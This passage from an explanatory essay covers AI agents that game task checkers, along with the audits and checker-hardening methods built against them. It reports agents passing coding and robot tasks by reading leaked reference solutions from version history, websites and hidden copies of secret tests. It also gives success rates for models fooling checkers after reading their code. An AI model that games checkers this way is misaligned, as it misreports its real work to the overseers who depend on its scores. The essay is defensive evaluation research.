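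The evidence for the audit's accuracy is limited. Two researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31 when they used all three categories. The automatic judges matched them on all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases. Even for clear cases, zero errors in 31 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

Luo and colleagues also followed three repairs, which show why it isn't enough to confirm that a known exploit has stopped working.

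- In a programming task, the official solution was available in the version history. Its identifier also appeared in a settings file, but the test software never used that part of the file, so removing the identifier would have changed nothing. The researchers had to remove the history from the environment in which the agent worked.
- In a task about describing a robot, three models found the reference answer on different websites. Blocking one site would have left the others, so the researchers cut off internet access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed, without any access to the reference.
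- In another programming task, the repair blocked the recorded route to a secret test, and a replay of the old exploit failed. But a second copy remained elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts read it.

After the researchers removed the second copy, new attempts by two models did not reach the secret test. This is encouraging but far from proof that no third route exists. If agents found such a route one time in seven, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and number of attempts they tried.

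### Setting an attacker on the checker

Designers can also look for exploits before anyone relies on the scores. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three strong models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. The models could not see the checkers' code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. Another model decided which passes were exploits. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for the first 49 of the 409 tasks and found no false alarms.

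They then tried to repair checkers automatically. Their method begins by moving the checker to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs to grade, so the agent can't alter the checker directly. After that, an attacking model reads the checker's code and looks for a way to pass without solving the task. If it finds one, a repairing model proposes a change. The change has to meet three conditions:

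- A reviewer finds that it does not remove important checks or alter the task.
- Every known legitimate solution still passes.
- A model that has not seen the solution or the checker can still solve the task.

The attacker then goes to work on the repaired version, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times. The researchers used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the repairs to 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, and tested the results with stronger models. These are the figures for Opus 5:

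| State of the checker | Normal attempts that passed | Attacks that worked, no hints | Attacks that worked, with published hints | Attacks that worked, after reading the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

So a weaker model can make a checker much more resistant to a stronger one. But an attacker that can read the checker's code still succeeds more than half the time, and later repairs help less: such attackers' success rate fell by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by only four in the last five. The low figures in the middle columns depend partly on the code staying hidden.

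Repeating the attack after each repair was worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on the same version and then made a single repair under the same conditions. Opus 5 could still exploit the repaired version in 83.3% of attempts after reading the code. In one task, each repair removed a weakness and the next attack exposed another, which could not have been anticipated when making a single repair.

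The three conditions guard against rejecting valid solutions. Without them, attacks made after reading the code succeeded somewhat less often, at 57.5%, but only 71.2% of normal attempts passed. A checker can always become harder to fool by rejecting more. In another task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new, valid solution needed. That new attempt exposed the omission, and the repairing model put the file back.

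The final figures are somewhat uncertain. Across the study's three task collections, Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, 201 of these resisted three attempts each. An exploit that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 201 are probably still exploitable. One of the three test attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol, also decided which attacks counted as successful.

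### Patch and rerun

A simpler approach is to run the search, see which flaws in the checker the winners exploit, fix them and run the search again. This requires no work in advance, because the search serves as the test. It worked for Karl Sims but failed for the physicists looking for new carbon structures.

The difference may come from how common genuine solutions were. Suppose a checker has three bugs, which random candidates trigger once in 100,000, once in a million and once in ten million tries. The table shows the share of passes that are genuine as the designers remove the most common bugs.

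| Bugs removed | If one candidate in a million succeeds | If one in 100 million succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.09% |
| The commonest | 48% | 0.9% |
| The two commonest | 91% | 9% |

After two patches, the checker for the easier task is useful. On the harder task, exploits still outnumber successes ten to one, and the designers may reasonably wonder whether there is anything else to find. Creatures can swim or crawl in many ways, while new stable molecules may well be rare, though nobody measured how common either is.

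Sims could also find the faulty code because he had written the simulator himself, and he could see that a creature's movement was impossible by watching it. Patching works only for exploits that somebody recognises, and a faulty molecule can be much harder to spot than an impossible movement.

### What a second check costs

Cheap and expensive tests work best together. Suppose a search produces ten million candidates. Checking them all automatically, at a hundredth of a cent each, costs $1,000. A careful expert audit costs $100 per candidate, so auditing all of them would cost $1 billion. Auditing only the best 100 would cost $10,000, bringing the total with the automatic checks to $11,000.

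This fails if exploits fill all 100 places. If one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug, ten million candidates will include about 100 exploits. If these all outscore every honest candidate, the expert spends $10,000 on 100 examples of the same fault.

The designers don't have to audit all the candidates, however. If the first five exploit the same bug, they can stop after spending $500. They then repair the checker or write a filter for that exploit, as the Go-Explore researchers did for routes affected by the treasure room curse. If the candidates were random and the designers kept them, rescoring them may be enough. If the search learns from its scores, much of its run will have gone into refining the exploit, so the designers have to restart it.

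Each failed round costs $1,500 in this example. Ten failed rounds followed by a successful one with a full audit would cost $26,000, still far less than auditing everything. The experts can save more by grouping similar candidates and looking at one from each group. They should also look at some low-scoring candidates to find false rejects.

A filter can make mistakes too, like the ones for Montezuma's Revenge, so the rerun needs a fresh audit.

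### What no test can show

All these tests require someone to know the right verdict. For Go or Kakeya sets, the written rule determines it. In most other tasks, the designers have never fully written down what should count as a pass, and they may discover what they wanted only when they see a strange result.

In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out, because the bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level. They considered this a poor strategy. As far as anyone knows, the game was working correctly, so neither a range check nor a second emulator would have flagged the behavior. Accepting the agent's score is a false accept only if the designers wanted progress rather than points.

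Gaia2's checker can instead reject acceptable solutions. If the written solution sends a message with one app and the agent uses another, the agent fails even if the message reaches the right person. Froger and colleagues assume that each task states the user's wishes clearly enough to rule out such alternatives. A real user might not have thought about which app to use, or might not care.

Even when a leak is planted, it can be unclear whether using it counts as cheating. In one run on Terminal Bench, Opus 5 opened the folder and found the full reference solution inside a test file. It told the user in its final report that it had used the file, and offered to redo the task without it. The monitoring software correctly recorded that the agent had opened the file. But nobody had told the agent not to, and some employers would be happy with a worker who used a reference solution and told them.
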